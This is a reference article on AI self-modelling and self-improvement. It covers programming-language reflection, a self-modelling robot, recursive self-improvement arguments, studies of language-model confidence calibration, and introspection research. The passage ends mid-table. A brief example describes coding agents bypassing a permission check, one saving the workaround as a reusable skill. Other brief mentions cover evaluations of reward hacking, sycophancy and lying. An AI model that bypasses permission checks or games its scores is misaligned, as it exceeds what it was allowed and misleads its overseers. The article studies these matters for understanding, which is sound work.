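# Self-Modelling and Self-Improvement in AI Systems

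## What self-modelling and self-improvement mean

A machine has a *self-model* when it contains, or can consult, a description of its own abilities, behaviour, structure or state. It improves itself when it makes a lasting change to itself that leaves it better at something. Computer scientists have written about both ideas since the early decades of the field. The question connecting them is whether a system that can report its own errors, or describe the hardware it runs on, could use that knowledge to improve itself, and what else it would need.

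Knowing about a weakness and being able to remove it are separate abilities, and a system can have either one alone. Suppose a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, gets nine in ten products of eight-digit numbers wrong. When a user asks how likely it is to get the next one right, it answers "about one in ten". The answer is accurate, but giving it doesn't make the model any better at multiplication. Now suppose a second model with the same weakness writes a short multiplication program, adds it to itself as a permanent tool, and uses it for every long product. This model has removed the fault, but it may not have discovered the fault itself, since an engineer could have pointed it out.

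### What a system can change

The second model added to the software around its neural network and left the network itself unchanged. That software is only one of the places where a change could be made.

| Layer | What it is | A change that might help with multiplication | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The text or action produced for one task | Rechecking a product and correcting a digit | That task only |
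| Memory | Notes and records kept between tasks | A saved note to work column by column | Later tasks that retrieve the note |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools, memory and program code around a model that make it an agent | A multiplication tool | Every task run with that scaffold |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the network turns input into output | Further training on worked products | Every use of those weights |
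| Training process | The data, goals and procedures that produce the weights | A better way of generating arithmetic exercises | Every model the process later produces |
| Substrate | The physical hardware, and the numerical format that holds the weights there | A more precise number format, if rounding causes the errors | Every run on that hardware |

Memory is strictly part of the scaffold, but it has its own row because an agent can change it without programming anything. Improving the training process doesn't improve a finished model until someone trains it again, and often the model that benefits is a successor. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) raises this difficulty with the word "self". If each generation replaces most of the source code, it is unclear what has stayed the same. He suggests that the system could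 instead be described as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how safety properties survive repeated updates, expresses the layers as a formula. The lasting state of a system at time *t* is *S*ₜ = (*B*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *θ*ₜ), where *B* is the substrate, *A* is everything the agent keeps outside its network (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and *θ* is the weights. The state excludes outputs because an output by itself has no lasting effect on the system. An updater generates candidate changes from experience, and an evaluator guides the choice among them. If the chosen change is *Δ*ₜ, the next state is *S*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₜ, *Δ*ₜ), where *F* applies the change. The survey points out that the formula doesn't guarantee that the new state is better than the old one.

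*Self-correction* is revising an output within one task, with no lasting change to the system. *Self-modification* is a lasting change that a system makes to its own memory, scaffold, weights or substrate, whether or not the change helps. *Self-improvement* is self-modification that makes the system better according to a stated evaluator. *Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing further improvements.

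The *evaluator* is whatever decides whether a changed output or system is better. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, a learned judge or the model's own confidence, and these differ considerably in how far they can be trusted. The definition requires a *stated* evaluator because, as Yampolskiy observes, general-purpose software can gain in one area and lose in another, so "better" means little without specifying at what. Gong and colleagues give an example in which two coding agents find the same workaround, which completes a task by bypassing a permission check. The first agent uses it once and retains nothing. The second saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and applies it again in later work. The second agent has improved itself as measured by the task score, but has made itself worse as measured by any evaluator that counts permission violations.

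### What a system can know about itself

A true statement about oneself can come from several sources, so it is useful to distinguish kinds of self-knowledge. *Self-monitoring* is tracking one's own performance or state while running, for example by estimating whether an answer is right. Two measures describe how good such estimates are. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. A model that solves 60 per cent of its problems and states 60 per cent confidence on every one has perfect calibration overall but no discrimination, so its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to recheck.

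*Introspection* is a stronger notion. It means forming true reports about one's own internal states because of those states, rather than by guessing from general knowledge. The first multiplication model may fail this test even though its report is accurate. Its training text could easily have contained remarks that language models are poor at arithmetic, in which case it is repeating a fact about language models in general. *Privileged access* is knowledge of itself that a system gets more reliably or with less effort than an outside observer could. A self-model can be useful without privileged access, since an engineer's error log may be just as useful if the system can read it.

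### Reading a program's state and altering its operation

Designers of programming languages dealt with the difference between a program knowing its own state and changing it long before language models existed. Nierstrasz's lecture slides, *Reflection*, take the standard terms from a 1993 chapter by Bobrow, Gabriel and White. A program *reflects* when, as it runs, it handles data that represents its own state. One kind of reflection is *introspection*, which in the programmer's sense is a program's ability to observe and reason about its own state. The other is *intercession*, its ability to modify that state or to alter how the machine interprets the program. Both depend on *reification*, the encoding of execution state as data.

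The Smalltalk language provides a small example of both. A program can take a point with coordinates (10, 3) and read its private variable *x*, which is introspection. It can then change *x* to 33, which moves the point to (33, 3). Java mostly supports introspection. A running program can look up one of its classes by name and call the methods it finds there, but it cannot ordinarily compile a new method. A Java program that inspects its own classes is roughly like the first multiplication model.

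Brian Cantwell Smith's MIT thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), set out a theory of programs that reason about themselves. Its central concern was what a self-description needs to be useful. Smith required the description to be *causally connected* to the system in both directions, so that the system's behaviour informs the description and the description can change the behaviour. His example is a canoeist who capsizes, swims ashore and works out that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy. He needs to remember what he was doing just before he fell in to have anything to analyse, and the analysis is worthless if he then paddles exactly as before.

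Accuracy alone does not secure this. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, including itself, but Smith points out that such a simulation makes no difference to the machine underneath. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compares this to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the story is about him. The same paper describes 3-Lisp, a programming language built to meet the requirement. At any moment, a 3-Lisp program can obtain a description of its own computation in progress, edit it, and continue from the edited version. Smith defines the language as an infinite tower of self-models, each running the one below, and shows that a finite machine can implement it. In practice, as Nierstrasz explains, a level of the tower is created only when a program requests it.

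Maes, in *Computational reflection*, illustrates causal connection with a robot arm. If an outside force moves the arm, the stored position changes to match, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. A system with this connection always has an accurate description of the aspects of itself that it represents. But Maes argues that the system must be unable to change some kernel of itself, because a program that could rewrite everything could also stop itself from running. Smith adds that a system can describe itself only in terms of some theory of itself, and that other theories would fit the same behaviour.

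Training a neural network does not guarantee either direction of the connection between the system and its self-description. When a language model writes "I am unreliable at multiplication", no mechanism guarantees that the sentence came from the state it describes, and writing the sentence does not change the model's weights. 3-Lisp's self-description is accurate by design, but whether a language model's self-description is accurate, and whether it can affect the model at all, are empirical questions.

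### From a fault to an improvement

The full path from self-knowledge to self-improvement has more links than Smith's two, and can be divided into seven steps. Their ordering was chosen for this reference to make the path easier to explain, and is not an established scheme in the literature. The multiplication case is the example.

1. Detect a shortfall. The model's long products are often wrong.
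2. Locate its cause. Perhaps it drops carries because it has nowhere to write intermediate results.
3. Devise a change: a calculator tool, a saved instruction, a new set of training exercises.
4. Have write access to the layer in question. A model that has diagnosed a fault in its weights can do nothing about it if it may edit only its notes.
5. Test the change against an evaluator, preferably on products that played no part in devising it.
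6. Keep the change, so that it is still there for the next task.
7. For recursion, get better at the earlier steps.

Self-modelling mainly helps with the first two steps. It can also help with the third, because knowing where a fault lies leaves fewer remedies to consider. It doesn't grant permissions, and a system still has to test a change it believes will work. A system can sometimes skip the first two steps by using blind trial and error, which tries changes and keeps whatever scores better without identifying what was wrong. A self-model is therefore worth having only if it makes the search shorter or safer, or finds changes that blind search would miss.

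A system may carry out all seven steps under someone else's direction. Whether it is *self-directed* depends on who picks the fault to work on, who picks the change, and who picks the acceptance test. If an engineer tells a model to fix its multiplication and supplies the test problems, and the model invents the tool, the model has directed only the change. Gong and colleagues use the term "loop closure" for a closely related quantity, the extent to which a system itself generates tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and commits them without outside intervention. They treat it as separate from how long a change lasts and from which layers the system can change. For example, a system could have full control over its own notes but be unable to change any other part of itself.

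### A robot that modelled its own body

A four-legged walking robot went through most of these steps in a form simple enough to inspect. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built it with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors but gave it no description of its shape. The robot had to infer its shape from how it tilted when it moved.

The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded the resulting tilt. An optimisation program then produced 15 candidate self-models that could account for the reading, each a simulated body with one possible arrangement of its eight limbs. Because many different bodies can explain one tilt, the robot searched for the movement for which the candidates' predicted sensor readings differed most, performed it, and used the actual reading to revise the candidates. After 16 such cycles, it used the most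 accurate candidate to search in simulation for a way of moving forward, then tried it on its real legs. Scientific American likened the gait to an inchworm's and quoted Bongard comparing the contest among self-models to natural selection.

The choice of movements made a measurable difference. When the robot chose its movements, it inferred the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs. It succeeded in 7 of 30 when it made 16 random movements before doing any modelling, and in 8 of 30 when it alternated random movements with modelling. All three methods used about the same amount of computation. Even the best method failed in more than half its runs, and the robot could not look at itself to see which runs had failed. However, runs in which the candidate models still disagreed with one another tended to have larger errors, though the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.425).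 The researchers used this disagreement to choose which model to continue with. This is a simple form of self-monitoring, in which a system estimates its own error from the information available to it.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed modelling from its best earlier self-model, keeping the arrangement of limbs fixed and revising only their sizes. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the robot's estimate was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the two random methods. The robot used the revised model to find a new gait, which the magazine described as a hobble, and kept moving forward.

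Bongard and colleagues note that robots without a self-model can also recover from damage through physical trial and error, but that this takes hundreds or thousands of tests on the real machine. Their robot needed 16 movements to diagnose itself and did the rest of its searching in simulation. That is far fewer physical tests, but the experiment did not measure the self-model's contribution directly because both of the rival methods also built self-models. The robot also relied heavily on its designers, who supplied the simulator and the basic parts, limbs and joints, from which it built its models. The design also allows an external signal, rather than the robot's own sensors, to indicate that something has changed.

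By the definitions above, the robot improved itself in a modest sense. It stored a new self-model and a new gait, and it moved better with a broken leg than it would have without them. The researchers chose the goal of forward motion and the measure of success, while the robot chose the test movements, the diagnosis and the gait. It could not repair the leg, and it did not change its learning procedure. After a second injury, it would again have used 15 candidates and 16 cycles, and it would have recovered no faster.

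### Improvement that feeds on itself

Hopes and fears about self-improving machines have always concerned systems that do get quicker. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine would design better machines still, in an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later gave the name "seed AI" to a system that could start a similar process by modifying its own architecture and so raising its own intelligence. Such a system need not be very capable at first. Marvin Minsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, linked self-improvement to self-modelling and expected rapid progress once a machine "improves both itself and its model of itself".

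These arguments concern the last of the seven steps, and a system can do a great deal without reaching it. Yampolskiy separates three levels. The lowest is *modification*, where software rewrites its own code without getting any better. Computer viruses do this to escape detection, and some commercial programs do it to hinder reverse-engineering. His use of the word is narrower than the one above, which also covers helpful changes. The middle level is *improvement*, or weak self-improvement. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds and selects candidate solutions against a fixed measure of fitness. Such systems get better, but their method of improving stays the same, and returns usually diminish once they have found the easy gains. The top level is *recursive improvement*, in which each version is better than the last at producing the next and may completely replace the original method,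 more than once.

According to Yampolskiy, buying more memory does not qualify a system for the top level, because it makes the system faster without making it better at improving itself. Designing a new and faster kind of memory might. He classes improvement by mixed teams of people and programs as *indirect* recursive improvement, to distinguish it from the case where a system is responsible for all its own modifications. He says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself, as Good's argument requires.

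In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the top level. In September 2026, Gong and colleagues described recursive self-improvement as an active area of research, with systems that generate training data, revise their own tools and help develop their successors. They added that many current systems retain changes without altering the procedure that produces them. Those systems therefore belong at the middle level, alongside the robot.

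## How well models know when they are wrong

To detect a shortfall, a system needs to estimate whether it has succeeded or will succeed. Researchers can test a language model's estimates without looking inside it. They have the model attempt many tasks, ask for its probability of success on each, and compare those probabilities with the graded results. They can ask before, during or after the attempt, and the timing makes a difference.

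### Two scores for confidence

Suppose a model attempts *N* tasks. Let *p*ᵢ be its confidence on task *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The simplest score is *overconfidence*, the average of the *p*ᵢ minus the average of the *y*ᵢ. This can hide errors, because a model that is too bold on hard tasks and too timid on easy ones may average out to zero. The usual measure of calibration therefore sorts the tasks into bins of similar confidence and compares confidence with success inside each bin. It is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

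ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*p̄*ₖ − *ȳ*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of tasks in bin *k*, *p̄*ₖ is the average confidence in that bin and *ȳ*ₖ is the fraction of its tasks that succeeded. A perfect score is zero. The score depends partly on where the bins begin and end, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half:

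AUROC = Pr(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ Pr(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

where *p*⁺ is the confidence on a randomly drawn success and *p*⁻ the confidence on a randomly drawn failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so halving every estimate would leave the AUROC unchanged.

Two hypothetical models attempt the same ten tasks, and each solves four. Model A states a 40 per cent chance of success on every task. Model B states 95 per cent on the four it solves and 85 per cent on the six it fails.

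| | ECE (bins ten points wide) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.53 | 1 | 0.43 |

A user who takes Model B's numbers literally expects about nine successes and gets four. The *Brier score*, the average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², combines both properties. Lower is better, and stating 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. Model A scores better, but Model B's estimates would be more useful to a system looking for its own faults. Once a few graded results showed that 85 per cent means failure, the user could convert Model B's numbers. Model A gives the same answer every time, so no conversion could produce a ranking.

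### The early evidence from larger models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (learned weights). For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability that the model assigned to each lettered option. In the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, and the match improved with model size.

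The researchers then had each model answer an open question, showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

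They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. For each trivia question a model produced 30 answers, and the fraction that were correct was the training target. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. With no training on other subjects, the same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. Calibration transferred less well, and the predictions on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low.

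Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, and their confidence was read from their output probabilities. Users of current models usually see a percentage written out by a model that has had further training. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. These models looked very poorly calibrated, although flattening their output probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests.

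### Overconfidence in coding agents

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC better than chance, meaning they tended to give higher estimates for tasks they went on to solve. Stronger models did better on both measures only within the Claude family, so the 2022 trend did not continue in the Llama and GPT families. Most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at telling which tasks they would solve. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test so that reasoning models could not solve a task before estimating their chances.

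A second experiment penalized misplaced confidence. Each model played a contractor who was offered nine programming jobs in a row, earning a dollar for each correct submission and losing a dollar for each wrong one. Half the jobs were within the model's ability, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, the same as refusing every job. A model that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Earlier jobs and their outcomes stayed in the model's context, and the prompt included an instruction to learn from them.

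GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned roughly nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become more cautious, but its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better than before at telling feasible jobs from impossible ones. Even a model that ranks jobs only moderately well makes money once it stops accepting those near the bottom of its ranking. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, despite failing half the jobs. But their decisions were close to rational given their stated odds, so Barkan and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to bad estimates.

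Their third experiment used 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, estimated their chance of success after every tool call, up to 70 calls. As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs they went on to complete, so at first their estimates became better at ranking successes above failures. Their confidence on repairs they would fail then slowly caught up, and the ranking ended worse than it began. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

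Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used two agents running on the same model. The first attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software changes that often span several files. The second estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run it. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In one variant of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

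| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Gemini's reviewers predicted a 77 per cent success rate for agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Before the attempt, their average estimate was 99 per cent. Across all models and methods, large overestimates were more common than large underestimates. For failed tasks, 62 per cent of estimates put the chance of success at 0.7 or higher, while 11 per cent of estimates for successful tasks put it below 0.3.

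For all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it, although the later reviewer had more information. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval for GPT's early AUROC of 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the early estimate of the chance of success was 45 per cent, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The later reviewer read a tidy-looking change and estimated 82 per cent, but the change failed.

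Measurements taken partway through a task show why calibration and discrimination need separate scores. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through the task to 37 per cent at the midpoint and 17 per cent at three-quarters. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21 as the average fell past the true success rate of 27 per cent. Over the same period its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, because confidence fell almost equally on successes and failures. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence rose during the work. This may be because their models judged their own work in progress while Kaddour's read another agent's, but the tasks and models also differed.

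Asking the models to look for bugs gave each a lower ECE than either the early estimate or the ordinary final review, at roughly twice the cost of that review. Part of this gain arises because any instruction that lowers all the estimates will help an overconfident model. This seems to explain all of GPT's gain. Its estimates fell almost equally on successful tasks (0.11) and failures (0.12), and a standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews achieved an ECE of 0.01 without a bug search. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which would mean they had become better at telling the two apart, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

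### Results from the second half of 2026

Later studies of newer models also found that their confidence estimates were useful for ranking but too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were already solved or incorrectly stated. For the remaining 87, the model estimated its chance of success at 61.7 per cent on average, but it solved only nine (10.3 per cent) in about three weeks of attempts. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50 per cent chance.

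The model's AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 per cent or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use that ranking to decide where to spend computing time, but the evidence for it includes only nine solved problems, five of which came from two arguments. The model also chose its own problems, which favours those it overrates, so the calibration gap might have been smaller on someone else's list. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

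The best models are much better calibrated on ordinary exam questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models they tested on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the gap for the worst model was 59.6 points.

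Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked agents 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90 per cent confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5 per cent, but 82.9 per cent of the answers were right. When Anthropic's Fable 5 reported at least 90 per cent confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5 per cent and 94.8 per cent of its answers were right. The study is small, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

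Whether stronger models are better at predicting their own success depends on which models you compare. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a leading model with publicly available weights, and two models of about nine billion parameters. The tasks involved operating a computer through text commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the small models by 22 and 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

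The larger model has a smaller gap between predicted and actual success, but this doesn't show that its self-assessment is better by the same amount, because a model can become less overconfident simply by getting better at the work. Adding each gap to the model's success rate on the easier benchmark gives average predictions of about 86 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 77 and 80 per cent for the small models. These predictions are fairly similar, while the actual success rates ranged from 42 to 73 per cent. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88 per cent, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

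To separate judgement from performance, Suvarna and colleagues also gave all three models the same 32 attempts at each task, produced by Qwen3.5-9B, and asked them to pick the one most likely to have passed. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would have passed 42 per cent of the time. The two small models' choices passed 54 and 55 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.2's passed 65 per cent of the time. This supports the 2022 finding that larger models are better judges of answers, at least when the models differ widely in size. Among the strongest models, the evidence shows no steady improvement from one to the next.

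### Learning from a record of past results

The contractor experiment gave models at most nine results to learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a much longer record in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. For each past task, the record holds the model's stated confidence, its comments on its own solution, the graded outcome and a short lesson written afterwards. For a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share it got right. It then shows the model these cases and prompts it to name any recurring failure and state a new confidence. The final estimate is the average of that share and the new confidence.

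Zhang and colleagues tested four models on nine benchmarks. As a baseline, they asked a model the same question ten times and measured how often its answers agreed. The model's own record matched or beat this baseline on AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons, had much lower calibration error, and required a tenth as much answer generation. When agents declined the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence, their success rate on the rest rose by up to 8.7 points. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, except where the two models made different errors. This suggests that much of the useful information is about which tasks are hard, and it does not settle whether models have any privileged access to their own chances of success.

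Developers can also use past results in training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent's confidence at each step against the task's final outcome. It reports that even a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable early sign of failure.

### Knowing that a task failed without knowing why

A confidence score gives one number for a whole task, so an estimate of 20 per cent doesn't show why the agent is likely to fail. Sánchez lists several ways an agent could reach the same wrong answer from a set of documents. It may never find the right file, or it may find the file but not pass the relevant passage to the model. It may misread the passage, combine the facts badly or put a correct answer in the wrong format. The grader may also be at fault. A better search tool would fix the failure to find a file, misreading might call for further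 training, and a faulty grader would require no change to the agent.

A written review can provide more information than an estimated chance of success alone. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a change added a data field in one place, but another function would still leave it out. This reviewer estimated a 25 per cent chance of success, compared with the ordinary reviewer's 85 per cent, and the change failed. The review identified the fault in the code but did not explain why the coding agent had overlooked the second function.

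The lessons in Zhang and colleagues' record come closer to diagnosing the agent itself. In one example entry, an agent ordered groceries for the wrong day because it left out the delivery slot. The lesson is that a success code from the shop's software doesn't confirm that the order is right. The method uses that lesson to lower the agent's confidence on similar tasks, but doesn't change how it places orders.

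## Whether models have inside knowledge of themselves

An accurate self-report, such as the multiplication model's "about one in ten", may only reflect what is generally known about language models. To test whether a model has inside knowledge, researchers have to compare its report with what an outsider could have said.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, to have privileged access, a model must learn about its internal state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computing or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

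One control is to have a second model predict what the first will do. If the second model predicts equally well, the first model's self-prediction needed no inside knowledge. Researchers can also ask the same model what capable AI agents in general would do. If that answer fits the model's behaviour as well as its answer about itself does, the answer about itself contained nothing specific to it. Both comparisons use only the models' outputs. A more direct test is to alter an internal state and see whether the model's report changes to match, which can show that the state caused the report.

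### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They gave a model a prompt, such as a number sequence to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to suppose it had received that prompt and to say whether its answer would have been even or odd. For other prompts, they asked for the second character of the answer, or whether the model would have picked the option that made more money. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could just respond to the original prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

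Without further training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on kinds of task not in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, managed 31.8 per cent after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't be explained by one of them being the better predictor. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting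 itself was only 0.8 points.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed its behaviour on other prompts, but included no new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

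They suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would say and then reading off the property before producing a word. This would explain why the method failed on longer outputs. Models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, in this case whether they abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. A system looking for its faults would benefit more from predicting its sycophancy than from predicting the second character of a word.

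Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access is debatable. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can find out what the model would say by running it on the prompt. For a one-word answer, this takes an outsider about as much computation as asking the model to predict itself, so the model may have no advantage by the standard based on computation.

### Grammar and temperature

Similarity is also a simpler explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself. A model can more easily predict a system that works as it does, and Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) dealt with this by including nearly identical models, such as copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

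They used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other not. For a pair *S*₁ and *S*₂, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities it assigned to the possible replies. If a model has inside knowledge of its own grammar, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect more closely than that of a nearly identical model.

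The 21 models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and none received extra training for the task. All of them scored above chance by both methods, so they could handle the questions. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The researchers found no sign of a self-advantage once they accounted for how similar two models were. Models' answers correlated with their own probabilities slightly less than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in Wikipedia passages, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, gave the same result.

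Song and colleagues suspect that uncontrolled similarity contributed to Binder's result. They also accept that their null result, from openly available models that were not trained to predict themselves, does not rule out a positive result in other models. Binder's models needed fine-tuning before they could predict their own behavior, so the two studies may have measured different abilities.

The thermometer example comes from a dispute about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Other researchers had counted a model as introspecting if it wrote a sentence and then correctly judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from World of Warcraft. The models nearly always reported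 a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They did no better than chance at judging either their own temperature or another model's.

Models were unlikely to have inside knowledge of their temperature, because it is applied after the network calculates the probabilities of the possible next words. The network can infer the setting only from the resulting text. The failure shows that these models judged themselves by the style of the text, but it doesn't rule out access to states inside the network.

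### Describing one's own tendencies

Finding a fault usually requires knowing how often a behaviour occurs across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine behavioural evaluations covering demographic bias, sycophancy, capability, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), misuse and lying under pressure, and the conduct of agents. The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning and once without.

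Each evaluation has a set of conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each condition. For example, in the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts its rate in each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

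The researchers varied what the predictor could see and whom the question was about. These are the average correlations across models and evaluations:

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
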